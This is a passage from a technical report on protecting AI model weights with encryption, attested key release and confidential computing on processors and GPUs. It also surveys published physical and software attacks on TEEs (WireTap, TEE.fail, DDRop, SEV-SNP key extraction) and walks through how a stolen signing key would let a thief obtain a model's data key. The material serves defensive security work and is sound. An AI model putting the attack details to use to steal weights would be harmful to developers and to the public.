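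Dangerous capabilities may last longer. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2036, and the thief could remove its safeguards. Newer models might be far more capable but also better guarded, so an old unprotected model might still be the best one a criminal could get. Old weights might also reveal private training data, or help an attacker find weaknesses in later models built in a similar way.

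An old model is less dangerous if anyone can download an equally capable one, or if society has learned to defend against what it can do. Its cyberattack skills may become outdated fastest, because software companies fix the flaws that such a model would exploit. Its knowledge of biology or chemistry seems likely to become outdated more slowly.

Nobody can predict these dates well, but the decision about wrapping does not depend on them. Combined encryption adds about a kilobyte per server, so even a small chance that a model will still be dangerous in ten years justifies it. The data key is harder to deal with, because a developer that wants to be able to run an old model again has to keep its key, and if that key leaks, a thief who saved the ciphertext can decrypt it.

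## Decrypting and running the model

Once an approved server has the data key, it must decrypt the model's weights and keep them available for as long as it answers requests. The protection against theft then depends on where the decrypted copies are and who can access them.

### Why inference needs readable weights

Suppose one step in a model multiplies the inputs 4 and 5 by the weights 3 and −2 and adds the results, giving 2. AES might turn the weight 3 into 201. If the server used 201, the step would give 794, and every later step would depend on that meaningless number. A model that uses all its trillion weights for every token does about a trillion of these multiplications per token, and the server must use the real weight in each one.

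*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. A toy version multiplies every number by a secret 7, so 3 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 14. A server can add 21 and 14 without knowing the secret, and the owner divides the total, 35, by 7 to get the right answer, 5. Real schemes hide each number with small random errors, much as ML-KEM does. The errors grow with every calculation, and the computer must do a lot of extra work to keep them from making the answer wrong.

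*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method can increase both running time and data size by a factor of up to 10,000. Even simple image-recognition networks take minutes per image. With a 10,000-fold slowdown, a service that normally produces 50 tokens a second would need 200 seconds for each token and nearly 28 hours for a 500-token answer. The terabyte of weights could grow to 10,000 TB. These figures come from work on much smaller networks, so they are only a rough guide for a frontier model. But even if researchers made the method a hundred times faster, each token would still take two seconds.

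Another obstacle, besides speed, is that the answers come out encrypted. In the simplest arrangement, the key that decrypts them also decrypts the weights. To keep that key secret, the developer would have to decrypt every answer itself, which is impossible at a site with no network connection.

### The path through an ordinary server

On an ordinary server, the weights go through these steps:

1. A program reads the encrypted file from storage into the server's main memory.
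2. The main processor decrypts it there.
3. The server copies the decrypted weights to the GPUs over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-on devices.
4. Each GPU keeps its share of the weights in its own *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM).
5. For every token, the GPU's cores read the weights from HBM and multiply with them.

The encryption protects the weights only until step 2. From then on, anyone who controls the operating system or the *hypervisor*, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read them in main memory. In a cloud, the provider runs the hypervisor. The weights also cross the PCIe link as plaintext, and engineers testing new hardware routinely use instruments that record PCIe traffic. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an experiment that reconstructed a neural network exactly from such recordings.

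The weights spend the most time in HBM. Transferring them over PCIe takes seconds or minutes, but they then stay in HBM, unchanged, until the service shuts down. Jain and colleagues point out that common inference programs put them in large continuous blocks, in the order in which the model uses them. A thief with a raw copy of the memory can therefore work out where each layer begins without the program's own records, which makes the copy nearly as useful as the original file.

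*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a study of phone apps, gave early evidence that this is a practical problem. The researchers collected 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. In 41 percent of these, the models had no protection. Among the protected apps they tested, the researchers recovered models from 66 percent, using fairly simple methods of observing an app while it ran. They did not have to break the encryption, because the apps had to decrypt their models to use them, in memory that the phone's owner controlled.

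A customer who owns a server is in the same position as the owner of a phone, but has better equipment and a more valuable model to steal.

### A TEE that spans the processor and the GPU

NVIDIA's confidential computing starts with a TEE in the server's main processor, which must support either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. Both isolate a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how this *confidential virtual machine* works with a GPU. With the developer's data key added, the path is:

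1. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU carry out a Diffie–Hellman exchange and agree on a session key.
2. A program in the virtual machine obtains the data key after attestation and decrypts the weights.
3. The driver encrypts the weights again under the session key and puts them in a *bounce buffer*, a shared area of memory that the GPU can reach.
4. The GPU copies this ciphertext over PCIe, checks its tags and decrypts the weights into a protected region of HBM.

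The bounce buffer is necessary because the processor blocks the GPU from accessing the virtual machine's private memory. The hypervisor can read the buffer, but the data there is encrypted, as is anything captured by a device recording PCIe traffic. The processor's hardware also encrypts all the virtual machine's data in main memory, using a key the hypervisor never has.

Inside the virtual machine, however, the operating system and any other program with enough privileges can read the weights between steps 2 and 3. Chrapek and colleagues note that TDX requires users to trust this entire operating system. Intel's older SGX can protect a single program with a much smaller supporting layer, but they found it considerably harder to use for complex work.

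In confidential mode, the GPU also blocks some less obvious ways to get at the weights. It disables a debugging port used by hardware engineers and gives the server's remote-management controller only general information about the card's health. It also turns off performance counters, because detailed timings can reveal what a program is doing. A development mode turns the counters back on, which is another reason for the key-release service to reject machines in that mode.

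Newer hardware can avoid the bounce buffer by using two protocols, TDISP and IDE, which let the GPU exchange data directly with the virtual machine over a link that does its own encryption. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support both protocols. Direct exchange should speed up loading, but the virtual machine still handles plaintext weights.

### Decrypting only inside the accelerator

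Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that keeps plaintext weights out of the main processor. The accelerator produces its own attestation and receives the data key directly, while the host computer only passes on ciphertext it can't read. In HPKE terms, the recipient's fresh key pair belongs to the accelerator instead of to the virtual machine. The SL5 draft calls for the same arrangement.

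| | Processor TEE, then GPU | Accelerator only |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext in main memory | Yes, inside the confidential virtual machine | No |
| What the developer must trust | The processor, the virtual machine's software and the GPU | The accelerator and its firmware |
| Status | On sale with NVIDIA GPUs | Research prototypes |

An accelerator normally runs whatever instructions the host sends. A malicious host could send an otherwise normal list of operations that includes an instruction to copy the weights out. The accelerator therefore has to check its instructions as well as decrypt the model.

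*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for running encrypted models on Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. The researchers, most of whom worked at Huawei, built it by modifying the accelerator's firmware. The host sends the model and the user's data in encrypted form. Before decrypting them, the accelerator cuts off the host's access to the memory it is about to use. It verifies the operations and their order before running the model, and encrypts the answer before restoring the host's access to that memory.

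This added 0.91 percent to inference time for a model with 125 million parameters and 0.028 percent for one with 8 billion, both with inputs of about 2,000 tokens. The design needed no new hardware or changes to PyTorch, the popular software for building and running models.

These results are encouraging, but the test was small. One Ascend 910A has 32 GB of memory, and a model with 13 billion parameters ran out of space when the input exceeded 2,000 tokens. The terabyte of weights in the running example would need more than 30 such chips, with protected links between them. Dhar and colleagues also excluded side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. The decrypted model is in the accelerator's memory while it runs, so the design protects it from the host but not necessarily from someone who can read the memory chips.

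### Is GPU memory encrypted?

Published accounts differ on whether NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs encrypt the weights in HBM or only control access to them. With access control alone, the GPU blocks requests from unauthorised software and devices, but the memory cells hold the weights unencrypted. Encryption would also protect the weights from someone who bypassed the GPU and read the cells directly.

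For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the answer is clear. Chrapek and colleagues state that its HBM is unencrypted.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts HBM. Jain and colleagues describe HBM on both generations as access-controlled plaintext. Chrapek and colleagues wrote that the Blackwell B100 adds HBM encryption, but they had no access to one. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the closely related B200 and say that weights stay encrypted throughout, including in GPU memory. But they measured only speed and did not test the security. They list the connections that confidential mode encrypts as PCIe transfers, the command channel to the GPU and the links between GPUs, and leave out HBM.

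NVIDIA's documents suggest that Blackwell protects HBM with access control rather than encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper explains in detail how Blackwell encrypts PCIe and the links between GPUs, but it describes no such mechanism for HBM. It mentions keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", but this remark also covers Hopper, so it can't show that Blackwell encrypts HBM.

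The company's release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) are more specific, stating that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU encrypts its traffic with external video memory. The B200 entry is very similar but has no such sentence. A plausible reason is that the B200's HBM is in the same package as the GPU chip, while external memory has exposed connections on the circuit board that an attacker could probe.

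| Hardware | PCIe | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Access-controlled plaintext |
| Blackwell B200 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Probably access-controlled plaintext |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | Not supported in the 2025 release | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Inside one security domain | Inside one security domain | "Protected", method unclear |

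The last row covers NVIDIA's newer system, which NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes as a single protected domain of 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the connections between them. The document says GPU memory is protected, but that could mean access control rather than encryption.

A developer that plans to put a B200 in a customer's building should therefore assume that the weights sit unencrypted in HBM unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise in writing. That may be acceptable in a guarded data centre, but it is more worrying if the customer can take the server apart in private, especially since NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what confidential mode is meant to stop.

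### Decrypting a few bytes at a time

Jain and colleagues say that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much. A Blackwell GPU has a memory bandwidth of about 8 TB per second, according to VentureBeat, and Asad and Grunseid found that one processor core can process about 13.9 GB per second with AES-GCM. Keeping up with one GPU would take about 575 such cores, so the GPU would need dedicated encryption circuits.

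*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026), a design for smaller devices, suggests that such circuits need not cause much delay. It proposes a decryption engine between an accelerator and its memory. The weights stay encrypted in memory, and the engine decrypts them 64 bytes at a time, straight into a small store on the accelerator chip, so only the piece of the model in use is ever plaintext.

The engine saves time by generating the keystream while the memory is still fetching the ciphertext. It can start as soon as the accelerator requests an address because the keystream, as in GCM, does not depend on the data. When the ciphertext arrives, the engine only has to combine it with the keystream. On an Intel laptop processor, Naskar measured 4.2 nanoseconds for generating the keystream and 71.6 for the fetch.

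Naskar focuses on edge devices whose main processor and accelerator share memory. To show the danger, he ran three small models on an NVIDIA Jetson, a computer for robots and similar machines, and recovered every weight using ordinary administrator rights.

Tessera has not yet been built as a chip. Naskar used measurements on existing devices and a model of the design to project that it would reach 98.4 percent of the maximum memory bandwidth, but he describes his modelled speeds as idealised upper limits. The projected 22.1 GB per second is about 360 times slower than a Blackwell GPU's HBM, so it is uncertain whether the design would work at HBM speeds.

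Tessera encrypts each model's key to a permanent RSA key in the chip, so key delivery lacks forward secrecy. A future version could use a fresh key instead without changing the decryption engine.

### Links between GPUs

The terabyte model is too large for one GPU. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so eight of them have 1,464 GB. Each would hold 125 GB of weights, leaving some room for users' conversations.

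The GPUs constantly exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Each GPU keeps its own part of the weights, so most of this traffic is intermediate results. Someone intercepting an unencrypted link would therefore learn more about users' conversations than about the weights, although parts of the model may also cross the link during loading.

Eight Hopper GPUs can share one confidential virtual machine, but the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted, whereas Blackwell GPUs encrypt it. NVIDIA's August 2025 software allowed only one Blackwell B200 per confidential virtual machine, but Asad and Grunseid used eight in 2026. They found that encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent, depending on the type of transfer, and increased the time for a very short write between GPUs from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

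A model that needs several servers is harder to protect because confidential mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they normally would. The data has to travel through the main processors at both ends, with encryption at each stage. For H100 servers, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second without protection. A rack like the Vera Rubin NVL72 could avoid this problem for many models by putting 72 GPUs in the same protected domain.

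### How much slower the model runs

The main test of Hopper is by Chrapek and colleagues, who rented an H100 from Microsoft Azure and ran Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with and without confidential mode. They also tested Intel processors without a GPU. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, tested several models on B200s in a single server. NVIDIA published its own results for the newer B300 in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

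| Test | Model | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One H100 | 4.4–7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 | One Intel processor, TDX | 5.5–10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 | Two Intel processors, TDX | 12.1–23.8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3, 8 billion | One B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | One B200, modified software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
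| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Four B200s | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | B300 server | 1.0–7.5% |

The large losses on a single B200 come mostly from software. Every instruction from the processor to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters needed about 185 instructions for each round of tokens. Those delays total about 2.2 milliseconds, nearly all of the measured increase from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds per round.

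Programmers can reduce this slowdown by recording a long series of instructions and sending it to the GPU as one unit. In an artificial test, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode made each round take 2.4 times as long when the processor sent instructions one by one, but only 4 percent longer when it sent them together.

Another avoidable delay occurs when the GPU copies back each token. Standard software normally lets the GPU start its next calculation during the copy, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait. With 64 simultaneous requests, Qwen3's time to produce its first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and its time for each later token rose from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds. Moving the copy to a separate worker program removed almost all of the added time.

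Software can't remove the performance loss from encrypting NVLink, and the size of the loss depends on how people use the model. On eight B200s, the loss was 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048 tokens. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that delay over more tokens.

Both 2026 tests come from companies that sell confidential computing, and their headline figures slightly overstate performance. NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but its table includes losses of up to 7.5 percent. Still, the results broadly agree with the independent H100 figures. Jain and colleagues put the usual overhead at 10 to 20 percent and cite it as a reason most inference runs without this protection. That estimate seems too high for well-configured Blackwell servers.

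For a developer with 100 servers, a 3 percent loss from the protection itself means buying about three more to handle the same traffic. Bad configuration could raise the loss to 35 percent, which would mean buying about 54 more.

Loading also takes longer, but only once per launch. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second over encrypted PCIe in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with 51.6 GB per second without encryption. If all eight GPUs load their 125 GB shares at the same time, the transfer takes 13 to 36 seconds instead of about 2.4. That adds little to the half hour that CryptoTensors might take to decrypt and prepare the same model with its current software.

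A developer could avoid the doubt about HBM by running the model on Intel processors alone, which do encrypt their main memory. Chrapek and colleagues found that this was cheaper than using a confidential H100 for small models with few simultaneous users. But a 70-billion-parameter model on two processors took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than most people read. Running a trillion-parameter model this way is not realistic.

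### Weights that work badly elsewhere

Some researchers have tried to make a stolen model less useful instead of harder to steal. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tested several ways to tie a model to particular hardware.

Their "soft" locks let the model run elsewhere, but slowly or inaccurately. For example, the developer can fine-tune a model so that it works well at one level of rounding and badly at others. Chips differ in which number formats they support, so a thief with the wrong chip would have to run the model inefficiently. The lock could also frustrate a thief who rounds the weights to four bits to shrink the file. But he could undo it for roughly the cost of fine-tuning the model, which is small compared with the cost of training a new one.

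The "hard" locks scramble the weights with a *fingerprint* of the authorised device, and the model doesn't work at all without it. One fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to do a series of additions. The RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 gave the same result because they use the same chip design, so this fingerprint identifies a type of chip rather than an individual one. It also has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, far fewer than a data key has.

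A stronger fingerprint uses tiny manufacturing differences in a chip's memory cells that are unique to each device. Clifford and colleagues judged a lock based on this fingerprint infeasible to reverse without the device. The lock works much like ordinary encryption with a key built into the hardware. Locking the whole model this way would require a different file for each server, so it would make more sense to use the fingerprint to protect only the data key.

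Clifford and colleagues warn that none of their methods provides security on its own. They assume the thief has the locked model but not the authorised hardware, and don't try to stop someone with physical access to that hardware. The locks might therefore hinder an outsider who copies the file, but a customer with an approved server already has the device that unlocks it.

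## Published attacks on protected hardware

A customer with an approved server can run the developer's model but should not be able to copy it. Since 2025, several research groups have shown that current Intel and AMD processors cannot guarantee this if someone opens the case and fits a cheap device to the memory. Other groups have broken the protection on some AMD processors with software alone.

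What the attacker gets matters more than how much he spends. If he reads protected memory, he gets the secrets on that machine and has to attack the next machine separately. If he extracts the chip's permanent signing key, he can make a computer with no protection pass as an approved server.

### The memory attacks of 2025

A TEE in the main processor encrypts data before sending it to the server's memory, so the wires between the two carry only ciphertext. Three attacks from 2025 used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and gives the attacker access to those wires.

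*TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences, traces two of the attacks to the same weakness in the encryption. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is identical both times. An attacker who cannot decrypt the data can still recognise a repeat, which is sometimes enough to work out a short secret such as a key. Intel's older SGX for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up this changing encryption in the server version, which can protect up to 1 TB.

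Battering RAM used the cheapest device, which cost under 50 euros according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where the researchers work. The university said the attack needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. The researchers extracted sensitive data from protected memory. Battering RAM also bypassed the software fixes that Intel and AMD had issued for BadRAM, the team's related attack of 2024.

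Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they built their device from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and extracted the key used for SGX attestation. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes WireTap and Battering RAM as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4, an older type of memory.

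In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain how the WireTap group extended its attack to DDR5, the newer memory used in current servers. The group again spent less than $1,000, using tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated measuring instrument, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

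Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key on a fifth-generation Intel Xeon machine that had Intel's best security status, "UpToDate". The key let them forge attestations for both SGX and TDX. On AMD's Zen 5, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running in a confidential virtual machine. Those keys belonged to the program, so they would not let an attacker forge AMD attestations.

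The same researchers attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose approved machines all share one master key. They extracted one machine's private key from its TEE and used it to get the master key. This is the closest published parallel to 100 servers sharing one data key, and the stolen private key corresponds to d. Erasing d immediately after use would reduce the risk but might not remove it, because the researchers recovered Intel's key by observing a single signing operation.

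### DDRop

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another attack on DDR5 servers. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory, which an operator might notice. The new attack uses a small, low-cost board that works at full speed and that an attacker can install in minutes.

DDRop makes selected writes to memory disappear. When the processor later reads from the same place, it gets the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and the hardware cannot tell that the data is out of date. DDRop shows that Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP do not detect this replay of old data, contrary to Asad and Grunseid's claim a month earlier that TEE hardware detects tampering with memory, including replay.

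On both systems, the attacker can interfere with a protected virtual machine even if its software has no bugs. On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues also put the virtual machine into debug mode and forged attestations. A key-release service should withhold keys from a machine in debug mode, but it reads the mode from the attestation, so an attacker who can forge attestations can get around that check.

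| Attack | Equipment | Hardware | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Intel signing key | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Servers with DDR4, including third-generation Xeon | Protected data | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 with DDR5 | Intel signing key; a program's keys on AMD | Both: out of scope |
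| DDRop (2026) | "Low-cost" | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Control over protected data; forged attestations on TDX | Disclosure coordinated with both |

All four attacks need physical access. DDRop also needs control of the server (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026), and Chuang and colleagues had to modify the operating system for TEE.fail. These additional requirements are a serious obstacle for a burglar but not for a customer or cloud operator, who already controls the software.

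Servers on sale in 2026 are still vulnerable. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected by TEE.fail. It has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption with a microcode update, the usual way to fix a processor after sale. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is "not realistic as of 2026".

### How a stolen signing key defeats the release check

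In the earlier toy example, a customer tried to replace the server's public key, 8, with his own, 10. He failed because the signature on the attestation no longer matched. If he has stolen a signing key, he can write a new attestation containing the 10 and sign it himself. The key-release service then goes through its normal checks:

1. The signature is valid, because it comes from a genuine chip's key.
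2. The attestation contains the latest challenge.
3. The measurement is on the approved list, because the customer can claim any measurement he likes.
4. The service therefore wraps the data key for public key 10. If the sender's ephemeral key is again 15, the shared value is 10¹⁵ mod 23 = 5.
5. The customer receives the 19 that the service sends with the package. His private key is 3, so he calculates 19³ mod 23, which is also 5, and opens the package.

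The encryption has worked as designed. HPKE lets only the holder of the private key open the package, and here the thief holds that key. A longer key or a post-quantum method would not help, because the service has encrypted the package for the wrong recipient. Encrypting GPU memory would not help either, since the thief can decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer and save them to disk.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the main part of this. They signed false Intel attestations on machines without any TEE protection. The forum post reports that one attestation with nonsensical measurements still passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also presented an NVIDIA GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them run two applications, including a front end for a language model, outside any TEE while appearing to have NVIDIA's confidential computing switched on.

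The study does not report using the forgeries to obtain a commercial model's data key. But a key-release service that relied only on these attestations would accept a forgery and release the key. With one data key for all 100 servers, a single forgery would be enough to decrypt the whole model.

The researchers did not need to extract a signing key from the GPU. A stolen processor key would not be enough to open the package in a design where the accelerator receives the data key directly. That is a good reason to prefer such designs, but they are still research prototypes.

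A stolen signing key also stays useful longer than a stolen data key, because the thief can use it to request each new version of the model until the service stops accepting the chip it came from.

### Attacks that use only software

Physical security does not protect against an attacker who has taken over the server's software remotely. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) assumed an attacker with full control of the host and its firmware but no physical access. They attacked AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP, and extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys.

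AMD had designed these keys to limit the damage from old firmware. The chip starts with a root secret and hashes it repeatedly, stopping earlier for newer firmware. Version 10 can hash its secret once more to get version 9's, but the hash cannot be reversed, so an attacker who breaks version 9 shouldn't be able to sign as version 10.

An attacker who has the root secret can sign attestations as any firmware version. This defeats a key-release service that accepts only firmware above a minimum version, because a machine running old, broken firmware can present a valid attestation for the latest release.

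AMD published a security brief in May 2026 on the first stage of the attack, which lets an attacker run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD told Shen and Qin that the second stage, which extracts the secret, required no action because it depends on the first, which exploits a flaw disclosed in 2021. This reply is unconvincing because the versioned keys are meant to contain the damage when an attacker exploits an old flaw, and this flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a developer could refuse that generation and still accept later ones.

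Other work in 2026 describes attacks on SEV-SNP. *Mior* (2026) presents a software attack that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* shows how privileged software can recover data from a protected virtual machine through traces left in the processor's cache. AMD assigned that flaw the identifier CVE-2026-40671.

Intel's TDX has a related weakness. It stops the host from reading a virtual machine's memory directly, but the host and the virtual machine still share physical hardware, which makes side-channel attacks possible (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026).

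Software flaws are usually easier to deal with than physical ones. Shen and Qin report that AMD has fixed several such flaws with updates that also raise the version number in the attestation, so a key-release service can refuse machines without the update. The Milan attack is more serious because it undermines that method of recovery.

### Which attacks recovered model weights

The attacks described so far obtained keys or other protected data, or forged attestations, but the researchers did not demonstrate them on model weights. In a smaller group of studies, researchers recovered weights, mostly from small models or from hardware without full protection.

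Hermes, the experiment mentioned earlier, reconstructed a neural network exactly from recorded PCIe traffic. Jain and colleagues describe it as entirely passive, needing no access to the server's software and leaving no trace in the logs. The published attack should not work on a server whose confidential mode encrypts the PCIe link, but it remains a concern for ordinary servers.

Two studies recovered weights from inside a TEE. In *HyperTheft* (2024), Yuan, Liu and colleagues used patterns in the ciphertext of AMD SEV memory to obtain weights for a model that behaved like the original. Such a model is useful to a thief but is not an exact copy. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports recovering the first layer of a small neural network from Intel SGX with errors of less than 1 percent, though a thief could not run the model with that layer alone.

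Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues showed in *BarraCUDA* that edge GPUs can leak neural-network weights. The result is relevant to small models on customers' premises, but it doesn't show that the same attack would work on a data-centre GPU.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes a weakness in designs that keep only part of a language model in a TEE and disguise the rest. The weakness is in how these designs disguise the data, so a developer can avoid it by keeping the whole model in the TEE.

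In the largest recovery, Jain and colleagues copied the memory of an NVIDIA L40S GPU using TunnelS, a method in which a modified driver on another host reads the memory over idle PCIe capacity. They then reassembled up to 11 GB of a Llama model, or 16 of its layers, in about eight hours. The server was running ordinary inference software, and they assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and had one correct input-output pair to check the result against. The terabyte model in the running example is about 90 times larger than the portion they recovered.

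A thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the 32-byte data key to decrypt it. The studies that only recovered keys or forged attestations are therefore more worrying for this scheme than most of the studies that recovered weights. These results do not show that anyone can copy a frontier model's weights directly out of a TEE.

### What "out of scope" means in practice

Intel and AMD accept that the physical attacks work but say their products are not meant to stop them. Intel said in October 2025 that TEE.fail did not change its view that such attacks are out of scope. AMD also considers them out of scope and said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it therefore "does not plan to provide mitigations". NVIDIA similarly excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks, but that term hardly describes attacks using a device that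 hobbyists can build with tweezers.

This is a reasonable position for a guarded data centre. Chuang and colleagues note that vendors designed server TEEs for data centres and expected the operator to provide physical security. An attacker has to reach the right server, open it, fit the device and control the software. Cameras, locked racks and a rule that technicians work in pairs make that much harder to do unnoticed.

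The developer depends on the operator more than the usual description of confidential computing suggests. A trusted execution environment can protect the weights from an administrator who has only remote access, but guards and procedures have to stop a technician with physical access. RAND's high estimates for the success of bribery suggest that no single guard or technician should be able to authorise work on the hardware.

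Guards also protect only the machines in their building. A thief could buy a server with the same processor, extract its signing key at home, and use it to request the data key from the key-release service. The request would appear to come from a genuine chip of an approved type running approved software. Unless the service also checks which machine sent the request, security at the developer's data centre would not prevent this attack.

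When a customer the developer distrusts owns the server, the exclusion removes the protection the developer most needs. The customer can practise for months, ruin a few servers and try again unobserved. Equipment costing $1,000 is trivial compared with a training cost of tens of millions of dollars or more.

Chuang and colleagues advise that "users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud". A developer cannot follow this advice if the customer running the servers is also the suspected thief. OPAQUE's statement that its standard "protects the model from the customer" is therefore too strong for current Intel and AMD servers. The technology can stop a customer who only looks through files or runs ordinary administrative tools, but it is not reliable against one willing to open the case and hire a competent engineer.

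### Checking where the machine is

A normal attestation identifies the chip and its software but not the building they are in. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showing that an attacker can therefore divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

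Wrapping the data key to an attested public key reduces this risk only while signing keys remain secret. If one leaks, the developer needs evidence about the machine that does not depend on signatures made with that key.

The developer can keep an allowlist of individual processors. Before releasing the data key, the service checks that the attestation comes from one of the 100 processors on the list, not just from the right type of processor. A thief who extracts the signing key from a server he bought himself then cannot use it to get the data key. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or location checks.

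*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes providing evidence that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data centre. *TEE Anchor* suggests a related method in which an organisation endorses particular TEEs. Both methods require the developer to trust an organisation as well as a chip. A dishonest endorser could approve a machine that an attacker has altered.

These defences suit the guarded data centre, but they protect customer-owned servers much less, because the location check would correctly show that the server is in the customer's building. A customer who extracts the signing key from a processor on the list can impersonate that processor from any other computer. The developer could still use the list to identify whose processor the attestation named, which could help an investigation if the theft were discovered.

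### Rearranging the weights in GPU memory

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to protect against an attacker who can copy a GPU's memory or record its PCIe traffic but cannot access the software running the model. Such an attacker normally benefits from the orderly way inference programs store weights.

CloakLM makes the data harder to reassemble in three ways:

- It loads the layers in a random order, so their order on the PCIe link no longer matches their order in the model.
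- It scatters each tensor across GPU memory in pieces of 2 MB. The GPU's own address table tells the inference program where everything is, so the program runs normally. CloakLM can repeat the shuffle while the model is in use.
- It fills the idle capacity of the PCIe link with harmless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data over it.

Jain and colleagues tested it on L40S GPUs with three open models of between 8 and 30 billion parameters.

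| Measurement | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: address ranges stored in continuous memory | 91.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 14B: address ranges stored in continuous memory | 95.6% | 1.6% |
| Model that the attacker could rebuild in about eight hours | Up to 11 GB | Less than 64 MB |
| Time to copy 48 GB over PCIe | About 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |
| Accuracy of a small classifier rebuilt from PCIe traffic | About 0.9 | About 0.5, no better than guessing |

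The overhead is low. Shuffling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and did not measurably slow answers if the server repeated it at most once every thousand rounds of inference. The extra PCIe traffic slowed loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. In the running example, that would add a little over two minutes if eight GPUs loaded their 125 GB shares at the same time.

The evidence for the protection is weaker than it appears from the figures. The researchers did not have the equipment to record a real PCIe link, so they simulated the Hermes traffic in software, and their test model was a simple yes-or-no classifier. In the memory test, they showed that one method of reassembling the weights fails within about eight hours. Their stated aim of making reassembly cost more than training an equivalent model is more ambitious, and they did not measure that cost for a language model.

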